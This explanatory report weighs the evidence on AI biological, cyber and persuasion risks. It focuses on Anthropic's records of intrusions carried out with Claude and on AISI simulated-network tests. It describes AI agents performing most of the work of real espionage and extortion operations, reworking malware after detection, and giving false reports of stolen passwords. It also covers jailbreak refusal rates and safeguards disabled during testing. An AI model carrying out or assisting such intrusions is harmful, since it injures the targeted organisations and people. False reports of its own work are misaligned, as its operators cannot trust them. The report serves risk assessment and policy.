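# Why the evidence differs across AI biological, cyber and persuasion risks

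## What counts as evidence of an AI risk

General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain laboratory methods and hold a conversation on almost any subject. Governments, researchers and AI companies have closely studied three harmful uses of these abilities: making biological weapons, breaking into computers, and changing people's minds. The research on each is of a very different kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the evidence on AI risks as uneven, with robust data for some, including cybersecurity, and only modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others.

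A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone releases on purpose to cause disease or death. The fear is that a person with some university science but no laboratory experience could use a chatbot as a tutor, produce a dangerous virus and start an epidemic. AI companies have much the same person in mind. According to Zhang's (2026) survey, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI's published rules mention "novice" actors with a basic technical background, and Amazon's mention a non-expert.

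A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer, network or device, often to steal or destroy what is on it. The concern is that a small criminal gang without a skilled programmer could use an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) to attack a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weak points first, so better models do not necessarily cause more damage.

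Persuasion is harder to define as a risk, because most of it is legitimate. People worry about influence campaigns, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shift public opinion. For example, a few weeks before a close election, a foreign government might run thousands of AI accounts that each chat with an undecided voter and never disclose that they are machines. But the same skill can also do good. In one experiment with 2,190 people, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points.

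### The kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model to measure what it can do. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts who tried it. Scores can be too high if the model saw the questions during training, or too low if testers prompted it badly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that benchmarks are useful mainly as signs that a capability exists. They don't measure how likely anyone is to use that capability or what the consequences would be.

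A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can try an attack without harming anyone. Like a single puzzle, it tests what the model can do, but across a whole operation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those successes show that the model could string the steps together on a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

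An uplift trial tests whether AI helps people do a task. The organisers set all participants the same task and randomly choose which of them can use AI. In biology, the task is usually a harmless stand-in, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic test could break national security law or the treaty against biological weapons.

Research on persuasion also relies on random assignment, but its participants are the people the AI tries to persuade. In a survey experiment, recruited participants know that they are in a study and report their own attitudes, typically before and after they read a message or talk to a chatbot. A field experiment measures the outcome in people's ordinary surroundings. Researchers might, for instance, send AI-written messages to a random half of a town's voters and then check who voted. The setting matters because survey participants have to read the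 message, whereas Bengio and colleagues point out that a real campaign often spends more on getting its content in front of people than on producing it. Voters at home also hear opposing arguments.

The incident record shows whether anyone has used AI to do harm or tried to. It consists of documented cases, some of which also show whether harm followed, though many do not. For example, World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a deepfake video from before Ireland's 2025 presidential election that falsely announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after complaints, but how many voters believed it is unknown. The conference's definition of an AI incident requires a consequence such as injury, property loss or a violation of rights, which would exclude an attempt that a company blocked in time. This report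 includes such attempts in the incident record.

Incident records have obvious gaps. Victims keep quiet, companies choose what to publish, and Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. If no incidents are recorded, there may have been no attempts, or they may have gone unnoticed.

Finally, a trend series repeats the same measurement over time to show whether something is growing. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured in hours of human expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Trends in harm are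 harder to interpret than this trend in capability. One security report quoted by Bengio and colleagues found that identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, but a rise in recorded attacks can come from AI, better detection, or something else.

### Uplift and the comparison it needs

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have had, such as the internet. Suppose 100 people try a task with AI and 30 succeed, while 100 others try it with the internet alone and 20 succeed. The success rate with AI is 10 percentage points higher, or 1.5 times as high.

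Both figures are correct, but the ratio alone can mislead. If 3 people in 100 succeed with AI and 2 without, the ratio is still 1.5, but AI has added only one success per hundred people. Biology studies often publish ratios. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 for the model Claude Opus 4 and one of 4.16 for the accuracy of novices (people with little or no training in the field) on computer-based tasks, alongside several studies with no significant effect. Without the comparison group's result, readers can't tell how big an improvement 2.53 is. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish the scores of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together, with the uncertainty in each score.

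With 100 participants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the trial could not rule out that AI made no difference. With 1,000 in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 6 and 14 points. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" has therefore not shown that uplift is zero.

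The evidence for an AI risk can depend on what the AI is compared with. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written political propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda by human writers raised it by 23 points. On these figures, a propagandist who already employs writers would lose a little persuasiveness by switching to AI, so any advantage would have to come from cost or volume.

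Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK institute restricts the term to help with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to the next. By OpenAI's definition, a new model may provide little uplift even though both it and its predecessor add a great deal to what people can do with the internet alone.

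Keeping the comparison group away from AI is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can consult a chatbot at home after hours. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported occasionally using AI tools. If AI does help, its use in the comparison group reduces the measured uplift.

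### From capability to harm

Harm from the misuse of an AI model requires four things: the model has the capability, it gives a person useful assistance, the person makes an attempt, and the attempt causes harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quantifies a similar chain by combining estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.

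Suppose ten gangs each attempt a crime five times a year, with a 20% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 30%, the expected damage also rises by half, to $15 million. If AI also makes the crime easy enough to attract ten more such gangs, the expected damage doubles to $30 million. An uplift trial would not have detected this second increase, because its organisers decide how many people make an attempt.

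| Kind of evidence | Question | Link in the chain | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Can the model do it? | Capability | Whether a person could make use of it |
| Cyber range | Can the model carry out a whole attack? | Capability, and part of the attempt if the model acts alone | Whether real defenders would stop it |
| Uplift trial | Does it help a person? | Assistance | How many people would try |
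| Survey experiment | Does it change the views people report? | From attempt to harm, in an artificial setting | Whether the message would reach anyone |
| Field experiment | Does it change what people think or do in ordinary life? | From attempt to harm | Whether other places and times are alike |
| Incident record | Has anyone done it, and did harm follow? | Attempt, sometimes harm | How much AI contributed |
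| Trend series | Is it growing? | Whichever link the measurement covers | Why it is growing |

Because the probabilities of the links multiply, strong evidence on one link cannot make up for ignorance about another. Researchers often fill the gaps with expert judgement, which Murray and colleagues collect through structured rounds of estimates. They also note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk, at least for the models and people of those years.

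Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". He is right that tests cannot show safety, since a failed attempt in testing may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. But the claim that tests can reveal danger overstates what benchmarks can show, because on their own they provide evidence only for the first link.

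### When a rule treats a risk as proven

Regulators seldom call a risk "proven", so the word needs a definition. In this report, a regulator treats a risk as proven when it names the risk in a rule, attaches duties to that risk, such as testing or reporting, and justifies the rule by observed rather than possible harm.

The third sign is the most demanding, and it often depends on whether a source says that something is happening or that it could happen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the use of AI for cyberattacks as "already underway", but says that AI "could potentially" enable non-experts to make biological weapons. A rule based on the first kind of statement would show the third sign, but one based on the second would not, however strict its duties were.

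A regulator may have good reasons to act before harm is observed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that calls for more proof helped to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Bengio and colleagues point out that acting early also has a drawback, because early rules can entrench measures that do not work. But if the risk is an epidemic, a regulator who waits for observed harm will act only after the epidemic has started.

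A law can cover an AI risk without treating it as proven. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and publish their plans. The duty is based on possible harm, since the law defines catastrophic risk, in Jackson and colleagues' paraphrase, as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

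## Intrusions carried out with Claude, 2025 to 2026

Cyber has the fullest incident record of the three risks, and a large part of it comes from Anthropic, which can examine how people use its Claude models. When its investigators find an account used for attacks, they can follow the operation and often identify the victims. A bank that discovers a break-in will find it much harder to tell whether the intruder used AI, because the stolen data looks the same either way.

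According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, outside partners and public sources. The record therefore leaves out attackers whom all of these missed and those who used another company's model.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude to break into organisations in several countries. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed the operation to the Chinese state. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

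Press coverage sometimes confused the number of organisations targeted with the number breached. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, which counts every target as breached.

The campaign became known for how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours breaking into a network, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, while the operator's part took 5 to 20 minutes.

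People still made the important decisions. They chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval to start an attack, use stolen passwords and decide which data to take. They also built the software that coordinated the operation. The 80 to 90% figure excludes that work because it covers only the attacks themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building this software was the hardest part and took a lot of human work.

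Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over verification

Many security researchers doubted some or all of the report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) describes critics who called it "made up" and others who thought Anthropic had overstated what happened. Researchers particularly doubted the autonomy figure, as the headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) suggests.

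Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the most concrete complaint, pointing out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that an attack leaves behind, such as the addresses of the computers it came from. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish them so that others can search their own systems for the same traces. A company that finds a match can infer that the same campaign hit it too. Beaumont added that the techniques in the report were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

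Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those recipients could check for the attack themselves, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up, which ones standard tools could have done as well, or how often people had to step in. Publishing indicators such as the address of an attacker's server would not have answered these questions, because they can help show that an attack took place but not whether a person or a model was giving the commands.

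The attribution to China also rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic has not published. Klein said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that the targets would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, according to Klein. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch it. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, which is possible but speculative.

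Anthropic has since released more detail. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write that Claude gathered tens of thousands of one victim's internal records and that a person directed the final download. These details answer a little of what Easterly asked, but they come from the same company and investigation, so they are not independent confirmation.

### The cases from December 2025 to August 2026

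In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a much longer account of misuse with a chapter on cyberattacks. The report says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found. The attackers in the cyber chapter used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so these cases provide little evidence of what attackers could do with the most capable systems, which researchers have tested on simulated networks. Unlike the 2025 report, this one includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups.

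One of the operations, GTG-20006, was espionage that Anthropic links to Russia. The company says its findings fit public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, including some that appeared only in the group's plans or early scouting. Most of the recurring targets belonged to Ukraine's government, military and diplomatic service, and the group was also strongly interested in drone technology.

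Many of the attempted thefts succeeded. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, and used that access to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

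In GTG-20006, a person directed the operation and made each decision about whom to target. AI did much of the rest, from drawing up target lists to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and reworked it if so. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", attackers can now recover from detection faster than defenders can respond.

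The second large set of cases involves criminals. ShinyHunters is a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several separate clusters of people it suspects are affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. One affiliate broke into a company that supplies software to other businesses and, through it, extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

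Other affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the victim to pay. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic also reports that the criminals claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. This claim is weaker evidence than the other incidents, since extortionists have reason to exaggerate what they can do.

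These criminals typically gave the AI a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and let it work out how. Very often they did not understand the systems they had broken into. Even so, Anthropic says people remained heavily involved across its cases in choosing victims, reviewing results and making money from them.

For four operations, Anthropic's publications give both the number of targets and some idea of the results:

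| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks ran it | Organisations targeted | Results it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state group | About 30 | "A handful" of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked group | More than 20 | Email from at least 8 organisations, and other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Student and citizen records, and access to a retailer's systems |
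| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

In perhaps the most striking case, an activist working alone attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, broke into a third of the targets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic presents the case as a sign that AI has closed the gap between amateurs and professional hacking groups. It does show that one person with AI can do this much damage. But a collection of notable cases would leave out activists who tried the same thing and failed, so the one-in-three success rate can't be used to estimate how a typical activist would do.

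The AI's share of the work is also a poor measure of danger. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Autonomy lets an attacker work faster and against more victims, but the damage to each victim depends on other things, such as what data it holds.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru and colleagues analysed a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned in that year, chosen because the team had enough detail to classify what the person was doing using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

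Most of these people were preparing for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 of the accounts, or 67%, used Claude to write malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in. In the September 2026 report, by contrast, AI carried out or coordinated the attack in a majority of the cases. Some of that difference may reflect change over time, since the two periods overlap by only a few months, but much of it probably comes from the September report's selection of notable cases.

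Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. In the study's best-known result, the share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. With this many accounts, chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise, but it is hard to say what caused it.

The score has three parts. Up to 35 points depend on the person's intentions, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depend on how far the model could help with the request and on the type of access, with more points for tools that can automate actions. The last 30 depend on actual or potential consequences, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Because part of the score reflects the model's abilities, a better model could raise scores even if attackers kept making the same requests.

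Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain some of the rise. The way they selected accounts could have contributed too, if long, complicated operations are more likely to leave enough detail to classify. Claude itself graded each person's technical skill, which could be a weakness, but the team found that removing these grades hardly changed the ranking of the accounts.

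Counts of individual techniques are more direct evidence because they do not depend on the score. Between the two halves of the year, searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) fell by 8.6%. Both changes fit Anthropic's view that attackers increasingly use AI after they have broken in. But the changes are small, and better detection could also affect them.

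None of these figures measures how many attackers use AI. Guru and colleagues write that the number is growing, but the share of risky accounts within a selected group of banned ones can rise even if the total number of attackers using AI is steady or falling.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The Russian operation is the case best supported by outside evidence. Microsoft described attacks on hotel Wi-Fi networks at the end of July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's report came out, and had been observing them since early May. Anthropic says these attacks were part of the operation it calls GTG-20006. Microsoft found compromised networks in several countries and attributed the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Other organisations had also seen the attacks. Microsoft credits an earlier report by the security company ReliaQuest, and ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets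 Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions several American cities and places in India and Saudi Arabia.

There is little doubt that the hotel attacks took place, but the confirmation of AI's role is less independent. Microsoft says the group used AI for "a significant portion" of its operations, and it thinks the tidy, heavily commented code of one malicious program may point to AI. But it thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so its judgement may be based partly on what they told it.

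For ShinyHunters, too, outsiders can confirm the crimes more easily than the use of Claude. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*, a warning from an industry group for retail and hospitality companies, reports that thieves reached customers of the data company Snowflake through a third-party supplier and that ShinyHunters was demanding ransom. Snowflake confirmed that the incident affected a small number of its customers. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* reports that Google follows several groups that steal data under the ShinyHunters name. Salesforce Ben, a news site for users of Salesforce software, reports that the FBI took down a website the group used for extortion. But Anthropic does not name the software supplier whose 200 customers lost data, so readers can't match its account to any of these cases.

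Google has found evidence of attackers using AI models other than its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described "productivity gains" for attackers in late 2025. By May, the group had identified criminals with a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and it had high confidence that they had used AI to find the flaw and write the program. The code contained long, tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity rating, both typical of AI output. Google believes it may have stopped the criminals before they could use the program, in which case this is evidence of an attempt but not of harm.

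A later Google case does include harm. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced a campaign to someone who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. From there, AI agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The evidence comes from the victim's break-in, so the finding does not depend on an AI company's records of its own users.

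OpenAI took a more sceptical view in October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. Anthropic similarly says that none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The companies differ mainly on how much the speed and low cost matter. Anthropic thinks they let individuals do what used to take a team.

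### How much of the harm AI added

The record shows that people have used AI in attacks on real organisations and that many of those organisations lost data. It is much weaker evidence of how much AI helped the attackers, because nobody knows what they would have achieved without it.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm that people caused with AI. The company has no comparison group, so its analysts instead judge the speed, scale and depth of each operation. As evidence of speed, they cite a break-in at a software company that went from first access to mass data theft within hours. But ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale in any case, and readers can't tell how many hours AI saved without knowing how long such a theft usually takes.

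The judgements about scale have the same problem. Klein told CyberScoop that the Chinese campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. He may well be right, and he has seen far more of the evidence than his critics. But his figure is an expert's estimate of something that did not happen, and a well-funded state could presumably have hired the ten people, so AI would have made the espionage cheaper without necessarily adding to the harm. The lone French-speaking activist had no such team, so the same labour saving could have made a major breach possible.

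Researchers could make better comparisons. If a gang robbed ten companies in the year before it started using AI and thirty in the year after, the increase would suggest uplift, although the gang might also have recruited new members or bought a large batch of stolen passwords. Researchers could test some of these other explanations by comparing the gang with similar ones that did not adopt AI over the same two years.

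Gangs that don't use AI may be getting hard to find. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that every attacker now probably uses AI in some way and has benefited from it. The same article describes a group linked to China that ran its own AI model on hijacked cloud computers, where no AI company could monitor the group's prompts. If Hultquist is right, a study of uplift would have to compare attackers who use AI heavily with those who use it a little.

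## Tests on simulated company networks

The attacks Anthropic recorded involved its weaker models. Cyber ranges can give some idea of what attackers could do with stronger ones, because testers can run the newest models on them without safeguards. The UK's AISI has published a series of such tests, and the models' results improved very quickly during 2026.

### How a range works

A range is a set of virtual computers that testers set up like a company's, with user accounts, servers and security controls. AISI's *Incident Report*, about a test that went wrong in July 2026, explains that an AI agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works alone over many steps. An attempt succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal. When the testers know the route in advance, they can also count the steps the agent completed.

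The result depends partly on how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a model is allowed to use. In April 2026, AISI allowed 100 million per attempt, and the best model was still making progress at that limit.

AISI decided early on to automate its tests because it often has only a short time with a model before release, one of its researchers explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Software can repeat an attack many times in that period, whereas a team of human defenders would have to be present for every attempt.

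### From short puzzles to whole attacks

AISI's earlier tests were mostly short tasks, many of them "capture the flag" puzzles in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time in late 2023, and AISI put the figure at 50% by late 2025. Progress on the hardest tasks was faster. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

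AISI used tasks of this kind to estimate how quickly the length of task that models can complete doubles. Its earlier estimate was every 8 months, which means 2.8-fold growth in a year, and its later estimate was every 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. Help Net Security reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar pace in software engineering, where task length has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024.

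The ranges take much longer than these tasks. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step range. In April, Mythos Preview completed the whole range in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May it had completed that range too.

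| Range | What it imitates | Reported | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | April 2026 | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same network | May 2026 | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | May 2026 | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

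The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance, since there were only ten attempts each time. The results on Zero Energy are too lopsided to be easily explained by chance.

### The hardened network

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate systems, management and research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, helped review the design. AISI deliberately left a route for models to discover on earlier ranges but not on Zero Energy, so a model had to find weaknesses the designers had missed.

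The models were told to gain administrative control of the research section and received no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, including all 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher.

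The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

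The models ran existing hacking tools, but they also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several features of the test that made the attack easier. For example, AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature for technical reasons. The most important was a setup error that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a favourable position, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. Real attackers sometimes start with a similar advantage, such as a stolen password they have bought.

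The setup error also matters for OpenAI's own risk rating. One way for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber is to be able to plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit most of the definition well, but the models skipped part of the beginning of the attack.

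*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another evaluation, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had less dramatic results. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both evaluations can be right because they used different targets. The word "hardened" covers a wide range of networks, and Zero Energy lacked some of the protections that a careful company would have.

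AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to get the same help. OpenAI reports that in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some requests still get through, but a 15-hour attack needs many to get through, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk.

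### How long the February finding lasted

The *International AI Safety Report* concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. AISI's results for the older models agree with this, since even Opus 4.6 completed only half of The Last Ones on average.

Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps, but it failed in seven of its ten attempts. The February finding arguably still held, because it included the word "reliably". By mid-November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the finding no longer held even with that qualification, at least for an undefended network.

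The finding was reasonable when Bengio and colleagues published it in February, but a government that relied on it in December would have underestimated what the best models could do. If the length of task that models can complete grows almost sixfold in twelve months, annual reports are too infrequent to stay current.

### Comparing the tests with real attacks

Cyber researchers can compare models' test results with how attackers use the models. So far, the test results have come first. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, but the attackers in Anthropic's September report, which covers cases up to August, were still using the company's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

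British officials describe a similar gap. In late November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers typically combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks standard security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the models did original research to get through a network that already followed many of those practices.

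It is less clear whether the total number of attacks is rising. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same in early November. This is compatible with the NCSC's later statement, because existing attackers may simply have started to use AI.

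The time between tests and attacks may be short. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor or ban users. AISI found that, on 70 of its short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. If the same lag applied to whole attacks, criminals could have an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about March 2027. But this projection rests on a single comparison, which used puzzles rather than simulated networks.

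A failed range test also does not show that a model is safe. The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025 took place seven months before any model completed The Last Ones. Its operators made the important decisions themselves, so they did not need a model that could do everything alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy gives no estimate of uplift.

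### What would show that a range predicts attacks

Researchers could better test whether range results warn of real attacks by making predictions in advance. The rise in both test scores and AI-assisted attacks isn't enough evidence, since many things rose in 2026. Researchers could predict, for example, that within six months of an open-weight model completing The Last Ones, investigators will find a real break-in where AI did everything after the initial entry without human direction. If several such predictions came true, with a similar delay each time, a range result would work as an early warning. If models kept completing ranges and no such attacks appeared, the ranges would probably be leaving out something that stops attackers in practice. Investigators could also be missing the attacks, so the test would work best with detailed records like those Anthropic has for its own models.

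AI companies could also check whether models that get further in simulated networks also get further in real ones. Anthropic knows which model each banned account used and, in some cases, how far the attacker got. The comparison would have to account for the attackers' skill, since more skilled hackers may choose more capable models.

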